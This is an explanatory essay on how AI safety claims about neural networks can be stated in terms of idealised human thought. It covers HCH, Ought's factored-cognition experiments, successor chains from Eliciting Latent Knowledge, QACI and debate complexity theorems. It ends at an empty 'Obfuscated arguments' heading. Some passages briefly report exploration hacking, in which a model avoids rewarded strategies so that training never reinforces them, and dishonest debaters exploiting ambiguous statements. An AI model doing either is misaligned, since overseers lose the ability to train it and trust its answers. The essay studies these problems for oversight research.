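# Stating AI safety claims about neural networks in terms of idealised human thought

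## What is a safety claim about a neural network, and in whose terms is it made?

A safety claim about an AI system is a statement about how the system will behave in the setting where people use it. Nearly all the systems that concern safety researchers today are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values that developers set by training rather than by writing rules. But many of the more ambitious safety arguments begin with an idealised human process, an imagined procedure whose answers serve as the standard of correctness. The process might be a person who thinks about a question for a day, or a tree of people who can each consult copies of themselves (HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH"). Other arguments begin with a perfectly rational agent. Researchers can define such ideals and prove theorems about them, but developers deploy trained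 networks, so somebody has to explain why the theorems are relevant to those networks.

### What the description of a network contains

A network takes in a list of numbers and returns a list of numbers. *SpecRepair* (2021), a paper on repairing networks that break safety properties, gives the usual formula for a simple one with k layers:

N = f_k ∘ … ∘ f_1, where f_i(z) = σ_i(W_i z + b_i)

Each layer multiplies its input z by a matrix W_i, adds a vector b_i and passes the result through a fixed function σ_i. The entries of the matrices and vectors are usually all called weights, though strictly the vector entries are biases. Each layer's outputs on a particular input are its activations. Language models have a more elaborate layout, but can be described in the same way. The network takes in text as numbers that stand for words and pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each possible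 next piece. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

To train a network, a developer starts with random weights, chooses a score for how good the outputs are on some data, and repeatedly adjusts the weights in whatever direction improves the score, usually by stochastic gradient descent. Language models normally go through pre-training, in which they learn to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, and then fine-tuning on a narrower target such as human ratings. After training, the weights no longer change, and they determine the function the network computes. A full description of the network therefore includes its weights and layout, its training procedure, and its activations and outputs, which anyone with the weights can compute for any input. We have no description of a person that is nearly this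 complete.

A specification states what a system must do, precisely enough that each case either meets it or does not. The standard form in the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) requires that for any input that meets one condition, the network produces an output that meets another, without referring to the network's internals. A typical example, stated entirely in numbers and comparisons between them, requires the network to give the same label to an image and to every image whose pixels differ from it by at most some small amount.

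When a network's inputs and outputs have agreed meanings, a specification can be about something people care about. *CAMUS* (2019), a paper on specifications for perception systems, gives the example of ACAS-Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its inputs correspond to the aircraft's sensors and its outputs to commands, so a safety rule can be written as a set of inequalities between inputs and outputs. Researchers built a neural network version of ACAS-Xu and proved that it obeyed several such rules.

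### One claim, word by word

Now take a network that answers research questions, and this claim about it:

> For at least 99% of the questions asked in deployment, the network gives the answer a named expert would reach after a day's thought.

The example is invented, but real proposals have the same shape. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline an argument about an AI agent that does AI research inside a company, on tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days. Their central claim is that the agent makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε of cases. Here ε is 1%, and a mistake is any departure from the expert's answer. With D for the distribution of questions in deployment, N(q) for the network's answer to question q and E(q) for the expert's, the claim becomes

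Pr_{q∼D} [ N(q) = E(q) ] ≥ 0.99

The claim is less complete than its notation suggests. The weights define N, but D, E and even the equals sign still need definitions.

| Words in the claim | Can the network's description express them? | Why, or why not |
|---|---|---|
| "at least 99%" | Yes | It is a count |
| "questions" | Yes | Each question is an input |
| "asked in deployment" | Only afterwards, from logs | Which inputs will arrive depends on users |
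| "the network's answer" | Yes | It is an output, once one fixes the random choices between words |
| "is the one" | Only for identical wording | Two differently worded texts can give the same answer |
| "a named expert" | No | The expert is a person outside the network |
| "would" | No | For most questions nobody ever asks the expert |
| "reach" | No | It separates a conclusion from a guess |
| "a day's thought" | No | A network has layers and steps of computation, not hours of reflection |

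The percentage is the easy part. Suppose an evaluator draws 299 questions at random from D and finds no mistakes. She can then reject an error rate of 1% or more at the usual 95% confidence level, because 0.99 to the power 299 is just under 0.05. But she needs 299 of the expert's answers to compare with, at a day each, which is more than a working year. (An expert who has already worked through 298 of the questions may also no longer be quite the person the claim had in mind.)

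She also needs the draw to come from D. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) observes that current verification methods cover either the neighbourhood of one chosen input or all inputs, because the set of realistic inputs is very hard to define mathematically. For testing, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists two ways good results can mislead: the inputs in deployment may differ from those in the tests, and some inputs that cause catastrophic behaviour may be too rare to appear in testing but common enough to appear in use.

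The expert seems hard to define using only the terms in the network's description. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) describes a similar difficulty, which it calls the grounding problem, for a program that must find pedestrians in an array of pixels. An engineer can write down that a pedestrian has a head, a torso, arms and legs, but she then has to define "head" and "leg" in terms of pixels, which is no easier. Similarly, replacing "would reach" with "would write down after weighing the relevant evidence" adds several new phrases to define. The paper does have a partial remedy for pedestrians, a wire-frame model of the body that a person can read and a program can match against an image. It is hard to see what the equivalent would be for a day's thought.

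The word "would" is awkward in a different way. What the network would answer is well defined, because we can always run it on a question nobody has asked, but there is no comparable function to run for the expert.

### Three vocabularies

People make some safety claims in the terms used to describe the network itself, such as its inputs, and others in terms of the outside world, such as patients, bridges and aircraft. A common example in the alignment literature is a diamond in a vault, watched by a camera that feeds a network. A statement about the camera's pixels is about the network's inputs. "The diamond is in the vault" is about the outside world, and it could be false even if every pixel stayed the same, because a thief could take the diamond and tape a photograph over the lens. A third vocabulary is that of human thought, which includes experts, reasons, conclusions and days of reflection.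 The 99% claim depends on this third vocabulary.

Claiming that a network gives the answer an expert would reach after a day of thought is different from claiming that the answer is true, because the expert can be wrong. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay on the human side of AI alignment, considers a stronger ideal, in which the right answer is the one a person would give with all the knowledge in the world, unlimited time and help in avoiding their own biases. Philosophers call this state reflective equilibrium. The essay also casts doubt on whether the concept is well defined for actual humans, whose moral judgements come out of a messy combination of brain areas. So there seems to be a trade-off. Unlimited thought is nearer to the truth more or less by construction, but there may be no fact about where it ends, while an expert's day of thought is fairly definite but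 will sometimes produce falsehoods.

Buhl and colleagues need all three vocabularies in one argument. They define honesty as giving correct answers, and whether an answer is correct depends on the world. They cannot check correctness directly, so they compare the system's answers with those of an imagined computation M, which lays out every possible argument and counterargument and consults simulated human judges about each line of reasoning. Their claim that training has succeeded is about the network's weights, or the policies those weights determine.

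The word "ontology" has two uses in this literature. In its general use, an ontology is the set of things and properties that a description or a mind uses to talk about the world, so each of the three vocabularies has one. Alignment researchers also use "an AI's ontology" to mean the categories the system itself works with, such as whether anything inside the network stands for diamonds. This narrower use assumes that the network divides into a part O that sorts the input into categories and a part R that reasons over them, so that N(x) = R(O(x)). Cutting the chain of layers at any point gives an equation of that form, so the equation alone is a very weak claim. It becomes a stronger claim if R has to resemble reasoning, but it is not obvious that trained networks meet that condition, or that only one cut would. Trying to match an AI's internal model of the world to a human's is called ontology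 identification.

### When a result about an ideal carries over

Physicists reason from ideal objects to real ones all the time. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, takes a body of unit mass that falls from rest through a weakly resisting medium. With g for the acceleration due to gravity and k for the friction coefficient, its speed v obeys dv/dt = g − kv, and so

v(t) = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

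When k is small, the first term, gt, is nearly right early in the fall. Norton calls this formula an approximation, an inexact description of the real body. An idealisation, in his usage, introduces a second system, in this case a body falling in a vacuum, for which v = gt holds exactly. The expert who thinks for a day is an idealisation in this sense. She is a system separate from the network, and the hope is that some of her properties describe it well enough.

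The speed calculated for a fall in a vacuum has a relative error of about kt/2, so it agrees with the real speed to within 1% while kt stays below roughly 0.02. Later, the real body levels off at a speed of g/k while the ideal one keeps accelerating. An experimenter can check whether the vacuum result is accurate enough for a particular stone by measuring k and timing the fall.

The philosopher Ronald Laymon proposed a general condition for this kind of inference, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* summarises. The closer a system's properties come to the ideal, the closer its behaviour must come to the ideal's behaviour. This can fail even in simple cases. Norton stretches a sphere of radius 1 along one axis into a longer and longer ellipsoid, whose limit is an infinite cylinder. The cylinder's ratio of surface area to volume is 2, but the ellipsoid's ratio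 tends to 3π/4, about 2.36. Using the cylinder to estimate the ratio for a very long ellipsoid would therefore give an answer about 15% too low, and stretching the ellipsoid further would not remove the error.

Luo and Chua (2026) argue in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* that physicists justify an idealised model by showing that it is close to something more realistic, which can be another, less idealised model. They also argue that what counts as close depends on the model's purpose. A stick figure is close enough to a person for studying how the legs swing in walking, but not for studying facial expressions. Safety arguments that use an idealised model of human thought therefore don't have to wait for a finished theory of human thought.

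Such claims do need a counterpart to k, the one measurable number that connects the ideal falling body to the real one. A theorem about an ideal transfers to a network if the network meets the theorem's assumptions, exactly or closely enough for the conclusion to hold. But no known quantity links an expert's day of thought to a set of weights in the way k does for the falling body, and this looks like a worse problem than any shortage of theorems. Buhl and colleagues face it in the form of Laymon's condition. Training can reproduce only a slightly perturbed version of M, so they have to assume stability, meaning that small changes in the computation's input probabilities do not change its result. They are not yet sure how to support this assumption, and they leave the box for its evidence blank.

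### Four steps from the ideal to the network

Developers and regulators need safety arguments that they can inspect. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. Clymer and colleagues propose a version in which the developer also states a deployment period and argues that the probability of a catastrophe within it is below some threshold, such as 0.1%.

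The 99% claim would be only one part of a safety case. It allows 100 wrong answers in 10,000 questions, and those could be wrong answers to any of the questions. The safety case therefore also needs a claim that those 100 errors cannot do serious damage. Buhl and colleagues conservatively treat every error as the worst possible one, and they confine their argument to a low-stakes setting, where a small number of bad decisions can do only a small amount of harm.

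To get from an ideal to a deployed network, an argument has to pass four steps:

1. Define the ideal. For the 99% claim this means settling who the expert is, what she may consult and what counts as her answer, so that E(q) is one definite thing for every question.
2. Prove something about it, for instance that in a certain training game the best strategy is to give the answer E(q).
3. Show that training yields a network that meets the proof's assumptions. A theorem about best play covers a network only if training has brought it to best play, or near enough.
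4. Check the deployed network, on the questions it actually receives.

The sketch by Buhl and colleagues comes close to this pattern. Its training game is debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer before a human or simulated judge, and its ideal is M. Buhl and colleagues want a proof that near-best play limits mistakes to a small fraction of cases, evidence that training has reached such play, and continued training during deployment to keep the error rate from rising. They consider the evidence about training a major gap. A model might avoid strategies that would have earned it reward, so that training never reinforces those strategies (exploration hacking). Buhl and colleagues do not know how to rule this out robustly. They are hopeful about better techniques, but do not think anyone can yet make a strong alignment argument from the sketch.

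## What would "a human thinking for a day" have to mean?

An expert's day of thought can serve as a standard only if it gives one definite answer to each question. Otherwise a theorem about it has no subject, and an evaluator has nothing to compare the network with. Suppose the expert is a structural engineer, and the question is whether a footbridge can carry a crowd of 200 people. Somebody has to settle at least the following:

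- Which person. The engineer at 30 and the engineer at 50 are different judges, particularly if one of her bridges failed in between.
- In what state. She could be rested or exhausted, and she may or may not know that her answer will serve as a standard. If she remembers earlier questions, their order matters too.
- With what information and tools. The drawings, a calculator and a colleague's phone number could each change her answer. If she may consult the network under test, the comparison becomes partly circular.
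- In what words. "Is the bridge safe?" and "Is there any reason to close the bridge?" call for different amounts of doubt.
- Which answer counts, when repeated days would give different ones.

The last item alone can make a claim impossible to satisfy. Suppose the engineer would say yes on 90 of 100 repetitions of the same day and no on the other 10. If the standard is her answer on one fresh repetition, a network can match her at most 90% of the time, by always saying yes. A network that copied her perfectly, saying yes 90% of the time and no 10% of the time, would match her only 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. With enough questions like this one, no network could satisfy a claim of 99% agreement. Using her most frequent answer as the standard solves this in principle, but nobody can make her repeat the same day 100 times and wipe her memory in between.

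### HCH

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to build a long deliberation out of short ones. *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), a republication of his original post, describes a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine gives exactly the answers Hugh would give if he had the machine, so Hugh can consult copies of himself, and each copy can consult further copies.

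Write H(q, f) for Hugh's answer to question q when he has a machine that computes the function f. Then

HCH(q) = H(q, HCH)

HCH appears on both sides of the equation, so this is a fixed-point condition. HCH has to give the same answers that Hugh gives when he uses HCH as his machine. Whether exactly one function meets this condition depends on how Hugh uses the machine. If he passes every question on unaltered, the equation reduces to HCH(q) = HCH(q), and every function satisfies it. If he passes on a yes-or-no question and reverses the reply, no function satisfies it (unless answers can be random, in which case answering by a fair coin flip does). If he always breaks a question into smaller ones, and every line of questioning eventually reaches something he can answer alone, exactly one function satisfies it. We can find that function by starting with the questions he answers alone and working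 upwards.

In reply to a reader, paulfchristiano accepts that HCH is not unique when lines of questioning can go on forever, and that somebody would have to do work to rule out a bad solution. A simple repair is to limit the number of levels:

HCH₀(q) = H(q, no machine)

HCHₙ₊₁(q) = H(q, HCHₙ)

This gives one answer for each n, provided that H is itself definite. Christiano says HCH is easy to specify very precisely and is, for now, the best precise specification of "a human's enlightened judgment", though he grants that it has plenty of problems. But the precision is in the recursion, and specifying H still requires making all the choices in the footbridge example.

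People now call this version weak HCH. A copy receives a question, returns an answer and takes no further part. Strong HCH allows a longer exchange between copies, and their messages can contain pointers to other copies or to stored material. Someone working on a legal case could then give a helper a pointer to the entire case file without reading it first or guessing which pages the helper would need. In theory, this greatly changes which problems the tree can solve.

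People can talk past each other about HCH because they use it for different purposes. Some read it as a philosophical account of enlightened judgement and test it against intuitions about clear cases, such as the intuition that an enlightened answer should at least address the question. HCH could violate this, because a benevolent Hugh who happened to know a cure for some cancer might report it when asked about a footbridge. Others read HCH as a step towards an engineering scheme. They assume it would be good to have and ask how closely a real system could imitate it, and what resources that would require. Theorists treat HCH as a model of computation, like a Turing machine. They replace Hugh with a well-defined procedure and ask which problems the whole tree can solve, so their theorems can hold even if Hugh has poor judgement.

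### Thirty years of work in one-day pieces

Suppose each person in the tree has one day and asks ten subquestions, and there are four levels below the person at the top. The total is

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111 person-days

or about 30 years without weekends. With b subquestions per person and d levels below the top, the general formula is (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1).

The tree of people does 30 years of thinking in total, a career's worth, but nobody in it thinks for longer than a day. About 90% of the people are on the bottom level and have no one to ask. If every answer is a page long, the person at the top reads ten pages. Each person's day has to exclude the time she spends waiting for answers. The result takes five days if everyone asks all ten subquestions at once, but the full 30 years if each subquestion depends on the previous answer, because then only one person can work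 at a time.

A reader asked paulfchristiano to imagine a larger tree with ten levels, in which each person has a day and can make ten queries. This adds up to 1,111,111,111 person-days, or about three million person-years. He guessed that such a tree could get roughly from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers, but added that this was hard to know and that most people are less optimistic. The reader replied that a day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus.

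Nobody in the tree would ever know calculus in the ordinary sense, so the knowledge would have to exist in the pattern of questions and answers. Much of the disagreement about HCH is about whether this can work. Some decisions do seem to divide into parts that separate copies can handle. Someone choosing a town to live in could send one copy of herself to check the rents in each town and another to check the schools, and have other copies combine their reports. Engineering problems are often harder to divide. The cheapest fix for a faulty sensor may be a change to the software, and somebody who has seen only the sensor's data sheet is unlikely to think of it.

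### Experiments with short thinkers

Ought, a research organisation, used human participants to study factored cognition, in which a group does complex thinking while each person sees only a small part of the task. Ought (2018) describes two web apps for these experiments. In Mosaic, people work through recursive questions and answers, much as in HCH, while in Relay they can divide the work as they like.

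In the relay games, players took turns of about ten minutes at a mathematical programming puzzle and left notes for the next player. According to one second-hand account, players spent their turns catching up, and the solution usually came from one person who ignored the notes. The groups certainly found the puzzles difficult, but it is unclear whether this was because of the puzzles, the teams or the software, so the games are weak evidence either way.

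Ought (2020) ran a more controlled test with film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was true or at least 90% confident that it was false. They then built a small tree of subclaims and supporting quotations, and a second expert added quotations that undermined the steps. Other participants each judged one step at a time without seeing the rest of the tree, and the claim passed only if every step passed. In effect, the expert who had read the whole review stood in for a person thinking for a long time, and the judges stood in for people thinking briefly.

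The analysis covers 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false, and 2,722 judgements. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. The results below use whichever cut-offs let through the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of the passed claims true:

| What the judges saw | Share of passed claims that were true | Share of true claims that passed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% (2 of 2) | 8% | 55% |
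| The claim with quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations, one step at a time | 91% | 42% | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%, so the trees did help. But Ought chose the cut-offs after seeing the data, separately for each row. Two other settings for the deepest trees gave accuracies of 59% and 55%. The results also don't establish a real difference between the one-level and two-level trees. That comparison matters most for HCH because HCH relies on depth.

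The mistakes are more informative than the averages. In one setting, nine false claims passed, and in eight cases the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film made a political statement and that the reviewer was excited about the film's spread. None established that he was glad the politics had spread, and in fact he cared about the film's artistic approach to history. The second expert could object only by quoting the review, and a quotation could not show that evidence was missing. In other cases a short quotation was misleading out of context. A 200-character rebuttal could not easily correct it, since the relevant context was sometimes spread through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters.

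These look like failures of communication between people who might each have done fine with the full text. Better rules might prevent some of them. Ought suggested letting the second expert write explanations, and using larger trees with simpler steps, but had not tried either. The design also made the task easier for the short thinkers, because people who had read everything built the trees. The experiment therefore tested whether short thinkers can check an argument, which is probably easier than finding one.

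Software development is a more encouraging example. Aghayi and LaToza studied microtask programming, in which developers build a program through small, separate tasks. They found no significant difference in code quality and see potential benefits for projects where speed matters most. But programmers have spent decades learning to design software in separable parts, so this is probably close to the best case for splitting up work. To be a general standard, HCH needs nearly every hard question to split well at every level of the tree.

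### A chain of successors

Another approach keeps the thinking in one place and lets the person change. It is a form of indirect normativity, which specifies what is good by describing a process that would work it out. In his blog post *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano defines the value U(w) of a possible world w as the rating he would give it at the end of an idealised process of reflection. He then proposes rating actions in the same way, so that the process can also settle how to handle probabilities and consequences. He argues that the process only has to be as wise as the AI to guide its choice of action, because the AI couldn't act on consequences it couldn't foresee.

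That leaves the process itself undefined. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, sketch one that works a day or so at a time. They assume an AI that honestly answers plain factual questions about the futures it predicts, which is the separate problem that most of their report is about. In a simplified world without chance, the procedure runs like this:

1. The AI considers many possible futures. The user questions it about the people in them and picks the one to whom she would most like to hand over her judgement. Usually this is some version of herself tomorrow. Call this person H₁.
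2. H₁ picks a favourite successor, H₂, from the same set of futures. H₁ doesn't exist yet, so the AI has to predict the choice.
3. The process continues through H₃, H₄ and so on for a long time.
4. The AI chooses its action according to how much it predicts the final delegate would like it.

Each choice is local. The user only has to notice, say, that one possible version of her has eaten today and another has missed a meal, without working out the long-run consequences of becoming either one. She can leave questions she can't yet understand to a successor who can. In the realistic case, which includes chance, each delegate chooses a probability distribution over successors. Somebody then has to decide how to combine the successors' views, which Christiano and colleagues consider difficult but solvable.

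The proposal also depends on three stated assumptions. It must be fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while the AI gathers resources on their behalf. We must be content with AI systems that mostly wait while people work out what they want. And both the AI and the people must be able to reason about the situation at least as well as the report does. If these assumptions hold, the AI doesn't need to predict the final delegate's opinions in any detail. It can keep people safe, preserve their options and find out later what they decide.

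A chain of daily handovers lasting thirty years contains about 11,000 days of thought, nearly as many as the tree's 11,111 person-days. But each successor in the chain can keep the previous day's memories, while each copy in the tree starts with a single question. The person in the chain can therefore learn calculus in the usual way, but might also change for the worse on any of those 11,000 days.

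### Pointing at a day that happened

Of these attempts, QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval", takes "a day" most literally. A computer generates a large random file and shows it to a user, who ponders it for a day and sends back another file as an answer. The contents of the two files hardly matter, because the files are used to mark a place and a time in the physical world. The AI's goal is then defined in terms of the answer the user would have sent if the first file had contained something else, such as a request for a good way to score the AI's possible actions.

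Leake and Persson, at the research group Orthogonal, wrote this out as mathematics. Their formal version has to find the user's file inside a model of physics, and it does so roughly as follows:

1. Begin with every universe that a certain kind of idealised quantum computer could generate, and assign each a weight.
2. To locate the question file q, search for pairs of programs f and g. Program f takes a complete state of the world ω apart into the file and everything else, f(ω) = (q, τ). Program g reassembles it with any other file of the same length, so that g(q′, τ) is a world with q′ where q used to be. The two must fit together for every possible replacement, so f(g(q′, τ)) = (q′, τ).
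3. Give each pair more weight if the programs are simple and fast, and if the altered world shares more of its past with the original.
4. Insert the new question q′, follow the altered world forward, and look for an answer file that carries a signature computed from the answer and q′ together.
5. Read the answer as a mathematical expression that scores actions, and combine the scores from all the candidate locations.

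The preference for simple programs is essential because, with a contrived enough f, one could "find" any file in any arrangement of atoms, just as one could use a suitable codebook to find any message in a telephone directory. Two extra files of observations, one from before the question and one from after it, help to distinguish our world from the other candidates.

The engineer, her mood, her tools and her access to colleagues are whatever was physically there between the two files, and the formulas don't describe any of them. QACI thus settles most of the choices by pointing to a physical situation, which seems to be its main advance over HCH. Someone still has to write the replacement question, and the result is a weighted set of answers rather than a single one. Leake and Persson leave open whether to combine the resulting scores by averaging or by a bargaining rule. The calculation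 ranges over all possible programs, so no computer could finish it, and the AI has to guess the result.

The user can also return an expression that calls for another day with another file, perhaps containing her notes so far. A single real day then becomes a long sequence of imaginary ones. Awkwardly, a user who opens the file and finds readable text instead of noise can infer that her day is imaginary.

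### Objections and replies

People reason badly about many subjects, and more time doesn't always help. Philosophers have argued for decades about basic problems of rational choice without agreeing. A tree of copies can correct random slips by having several copies do the same calculation and compare results, but it can't correct an error they all share. If the engineer misunderstands metal fatigue, all 11,111 copies in the tree will too. Ought's judges were different people, but they still shared a bias towards believing what they read. Their average credence was above 50% for most steps, even when the claim was false.

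In the earlier blog version of *Humans consulting HCH*, Christiano limits his hopes to a human who is "suitably prudent and wise". Christiano and colleagues add that our successors can build tools, including other AI systems, and can grow over many generations, so if they can't solve a problem, there is little hope that anything else can. This is a good reason to prefer human deliberation to the alternatives, but it doesn't show that such deliberation is reliable enough to support a particular claim about a particular network.

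Deliberation also may never settle. A chain of successors could go in circles, or end in different places depending on which of two books somebody read first. Small errors could add up too. If each of the 11,000 handovers had an independent chance of going permanently wrong, that chance would have to be below about one in a million for the chain to have a 99% chance of staying on course. This model is too harsh, since people notice some mistakes and go back. Christiano and colleagues consider the risk of drift essentially inevitable, because people already become who they are through a long series of daily choices. They may be right, but a safety argument that uses the last delegate as its standard is then subject to a risk of unknown size. Stopping the chain on a fixed date makes the answer definite, but it also makes the date part of the definition.

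Copies could also manipulate one another, even if they all mean well. One reader of the HCH post imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. If such a text exists and Hugh always consults his machine, a function that always returns that text satisfies the fixed-point equation. Less persuasive messages could still do damage. Suppose one copy in a thousand gets carried away and sends up an urgent-sounding message instead of an answer. A tree of 11,111 people would contain about 11 such messages, and the chance that it contains none is about 1 in 67,000. Most readers would presumably discard them, but the messages that get through would be the ones people feel most compelled to pass on, whether or not they are true, and a larger tree produces more candidates.

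Critics who compare HCH to an infinite bureaucracy expect it to fail much as real bureaucracies do. Defenders reply that real organisations suffer from conflicts of interest, which copies of one person mostly lack. This is a partial answer, because even colleagues who trust each other completely lose information and misjudge what others need to know, as the film-review experiment illustrates. Hugh could protect himself by ignoring anything unusual, though Christiano argues that a more guarded human makes the system less capable as well as more likely to reflect that human's interests.

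The chain has its own version of the problem. Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who picks a ten-second advertisement that leads the viewer, five years later, to decide to devote his life to making paperclips. The viewer sees nothing wrong with his deliberation. Their remedy is to compare the many futures that looked equally good to him in advance. In nearly all of them he saw a different advertisement and does not care much about paperclips, so the AI can discount the future in which he does. They also give a counterexample, in which ordinary air is unusual among all possible mixtures of gases and people might slowly lose their minds in most of the others. The same comparison would then treat madness as the normal outcome. They hope that explicit reasoning about unfamiliar conditions can deal with such cases, but have not worked out how.

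The remaining difficulty is that nobody can observe what a person would have said on a day that never happened. An evaluator can partly get around this for a single expert by paying her to answer a random sample of the questions. But if each answer requires the tree of 11,111 person-days, the sample of 299 questions needed to support a 99% claim would take about 9,000 years of human work. Training has the same problem. In *Humans consulting HCH*, Christiano considers a system that maximises the score HCH would give its output. He thinks this is more likely to produce good actions than the version developers could train, but nobody can supply HCH's scores.

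Christiano and colleagues point out that any agent that plans far ahead has to consider, at least implicitly, what would happen under different choices, so an advanced AI may already represent something like the necessary counterfactuals. They also find it fairly plausible that counterfactuals will remain an open problem even if the AI answers every factual question honestly. QACI replaces the word "would" with a search for programs f and g. This is precise, but a different rule for weighing the programs would define a different counterfactual. Two such definitions could both match everything the engineer has ever done and still disagree about how she would answer questions nobody has asked her.

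## What do the theorems about debate and human deliberation prove?

The theorems about debate and HCH replace the expert and her day of thought with a much simpler model. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) models the human judge as a function H that reads a question and some arguments and returns yes or no. H can be any algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. On an input of 100 symbols, an algorithm that takes n³ steps for an input of length n takes a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps takes about 10³⁰.

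Later papers treat the human as an oracle O, which answers any query in a single step. A computation can consult O, but nobody has a description of how O works. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) also lets O stand for other outside information, such as search results and camera readings.

Neither model includes psychological effects such as fatigue, flattery or misunderstanding unless they happen to be part of the function. The theorems also define a correct answer as the one that some stated computation using H or O would give, so a perfect debate will reproduce any mistake built into H or O.

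### Why one line of argument can be enough

In the basic debate game, two AI players, usually called Alice and Bob, each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides who won. One player's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The players follow one path through a huge tree of possible arguments instead of listing every advantage of each place. If both play well, the result of that path is evidence about the whole tree.

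A short logical formula shows why. Let x, y and z each be true or false, and consider the claim

∃x ∀y ∃z: (x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z)

In words, there is a value of x such that, whatever y is, some value of z makes all three brackets true. Alice defends the claim by choosing x and z, and Bob attacks it by choosing y. They choose in the order x, y, z. Alice should make x true and then give z the opposite value to Bob's y, which satisfies every bracket. If she makes x false, Bob makes y false and the first bracket fails.

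Alice can force a win exactly when the formula is true, so under optimal play, who wins shows whether it is true. The judge only has to put the three chosen values into the brackets, which checks one of eight possible combinations. With 100 variables there would be about 10³⁰ combinations, and the judge would still check only one, after 100 moves.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A program with 100 bits of memory can run for up to 2¹⁰⁰ steps before it has to repeat itself, so these problems can be far beyond any judge. But Alice and Bob can turn such a run into a short game:

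1. Alice claims that the program gets from its starting state to the answer "yes" in 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and states what its memory contains halfway through.
2. Bob says which half of the run he disputes.
3. Alice states the memory at the midpoint of that half, Bob chooses again, and so on.
4. After 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, and the judge checks it.

If Alice's original claim is false, at least one half of it must be false in every round, and Bob can keep choosing that half. If it is true, he never has a false half to choose. The formula has the same alternation (there is a midpoint such that, for both halves, there is a midpoint, and so on), which is why optimal debate before a polynomial-time judge can decide every problem in PSPACE. Alone, the same judge could decide only the problems in P, which are those a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. If a single AI system shows the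 judge a solution to check, the judge can decide the problems in NP, whose "yes" answers have short proofs that are easy to check.

By the theorem, each problem in PSPACE has some polynomial-time judge H that makes the game work, and whoever runs the debate gets to pick H. Nobody knows which H would be right for footbridges, or whether a real engineer resembles it. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only". They say debate's usefulness depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they consider an empirical question about each setting.

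### Cross-examination and HCH

A dishonest debater can make an ambiguous statement early on and decide later what it meant. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues introduced cross-examination to prevent this, in experiments with human debaters at OpenAI in 2019 (*Writeup*, 2020). The system saves a copy of a debater at the moment it makes a statement. The opponent can later question that copy, which has no access to anything said since.

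In theory, this also extends the class of problems the game can solve from PSPACE to NEXP. A problem is in NEXP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a program could check in exponential time. The proof may be exponentially long, and so too long for anyone to write down.

Suppose a short computer program describes a map with 2¹⁰⁰ regions, and Alice claims that three colours are enough to colour it without giving any two neighbours the same colour. Bob names two neighbouring regions. If one copy of Alice hears both names, it can always reply with two different colours, even if no valid colouring exists. But if separate copies each hear one name, every region needs a fixed colour. When no valid colouring exists, some pair of neighbours must share a colour, and Bob wins by naming that pair, with the judge hearing only two colours.

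Similar results hold for HCH when a polynomial-time algorithm replaces Hugh. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) showed that weak HCH, in which copies exchange only questions and answers, can solve every problem in PSPACE. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020) extended this to EXP, the class of problems that a program can solve in exponential time. EXP contains PSPACE and is contained in NEXP. Strong HCH, the version with pointers, can solve every problem in R, the class of all problems that a program could solve given enough time.

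In the EXP result, a copy can ask about one tiny part of a long computation, such as "What is in memory cell 40 at step 1,000,000?" The answer depends only on a few facts about step 999,999, so the copy asks other copies for those, and the questions continue back to step 0. Every line of questioning ends, so HCH has a unique answer here. But the tree needs as many levels as the computation has steps, which could be 2¹⁰⁰. If its depth can grow only polynomially, weak HCH can solve only problems in PSPACE. A tree with four levels below the top, like the one with 11,111 people, is far from either limit.

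### Where unlimited computing power comes in

In the debate about 100 variables, the judge's job is easy, but Alice can't choose x well unless she knows whether she can win against every later reply. Trying all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Cleverer methods help with many formulas, but nobody knows one that is fast for all of them, and most theorists believe that none exists. If they are right, no practical machine can play optimally in every game covered by the PSPACE theorem, or in every game covered by the NEXP theorem.

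Barnes and Christiano say in *Debate update* (2020) that they came to think they had been too optimistic in hoping that this wouldn't matter much. They had hoped that real AI systems might have compact ways of thinking about a problem that would take an enormous explanation to convey in full to a human, and that debate might let the systems explain only the disputed parts.

Limited computing power can hurt the honest player in a debate much more than the dishonest one. If it weakened both equally, debate would still favour the truth, but less reliably.

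### Obfuscated arguments

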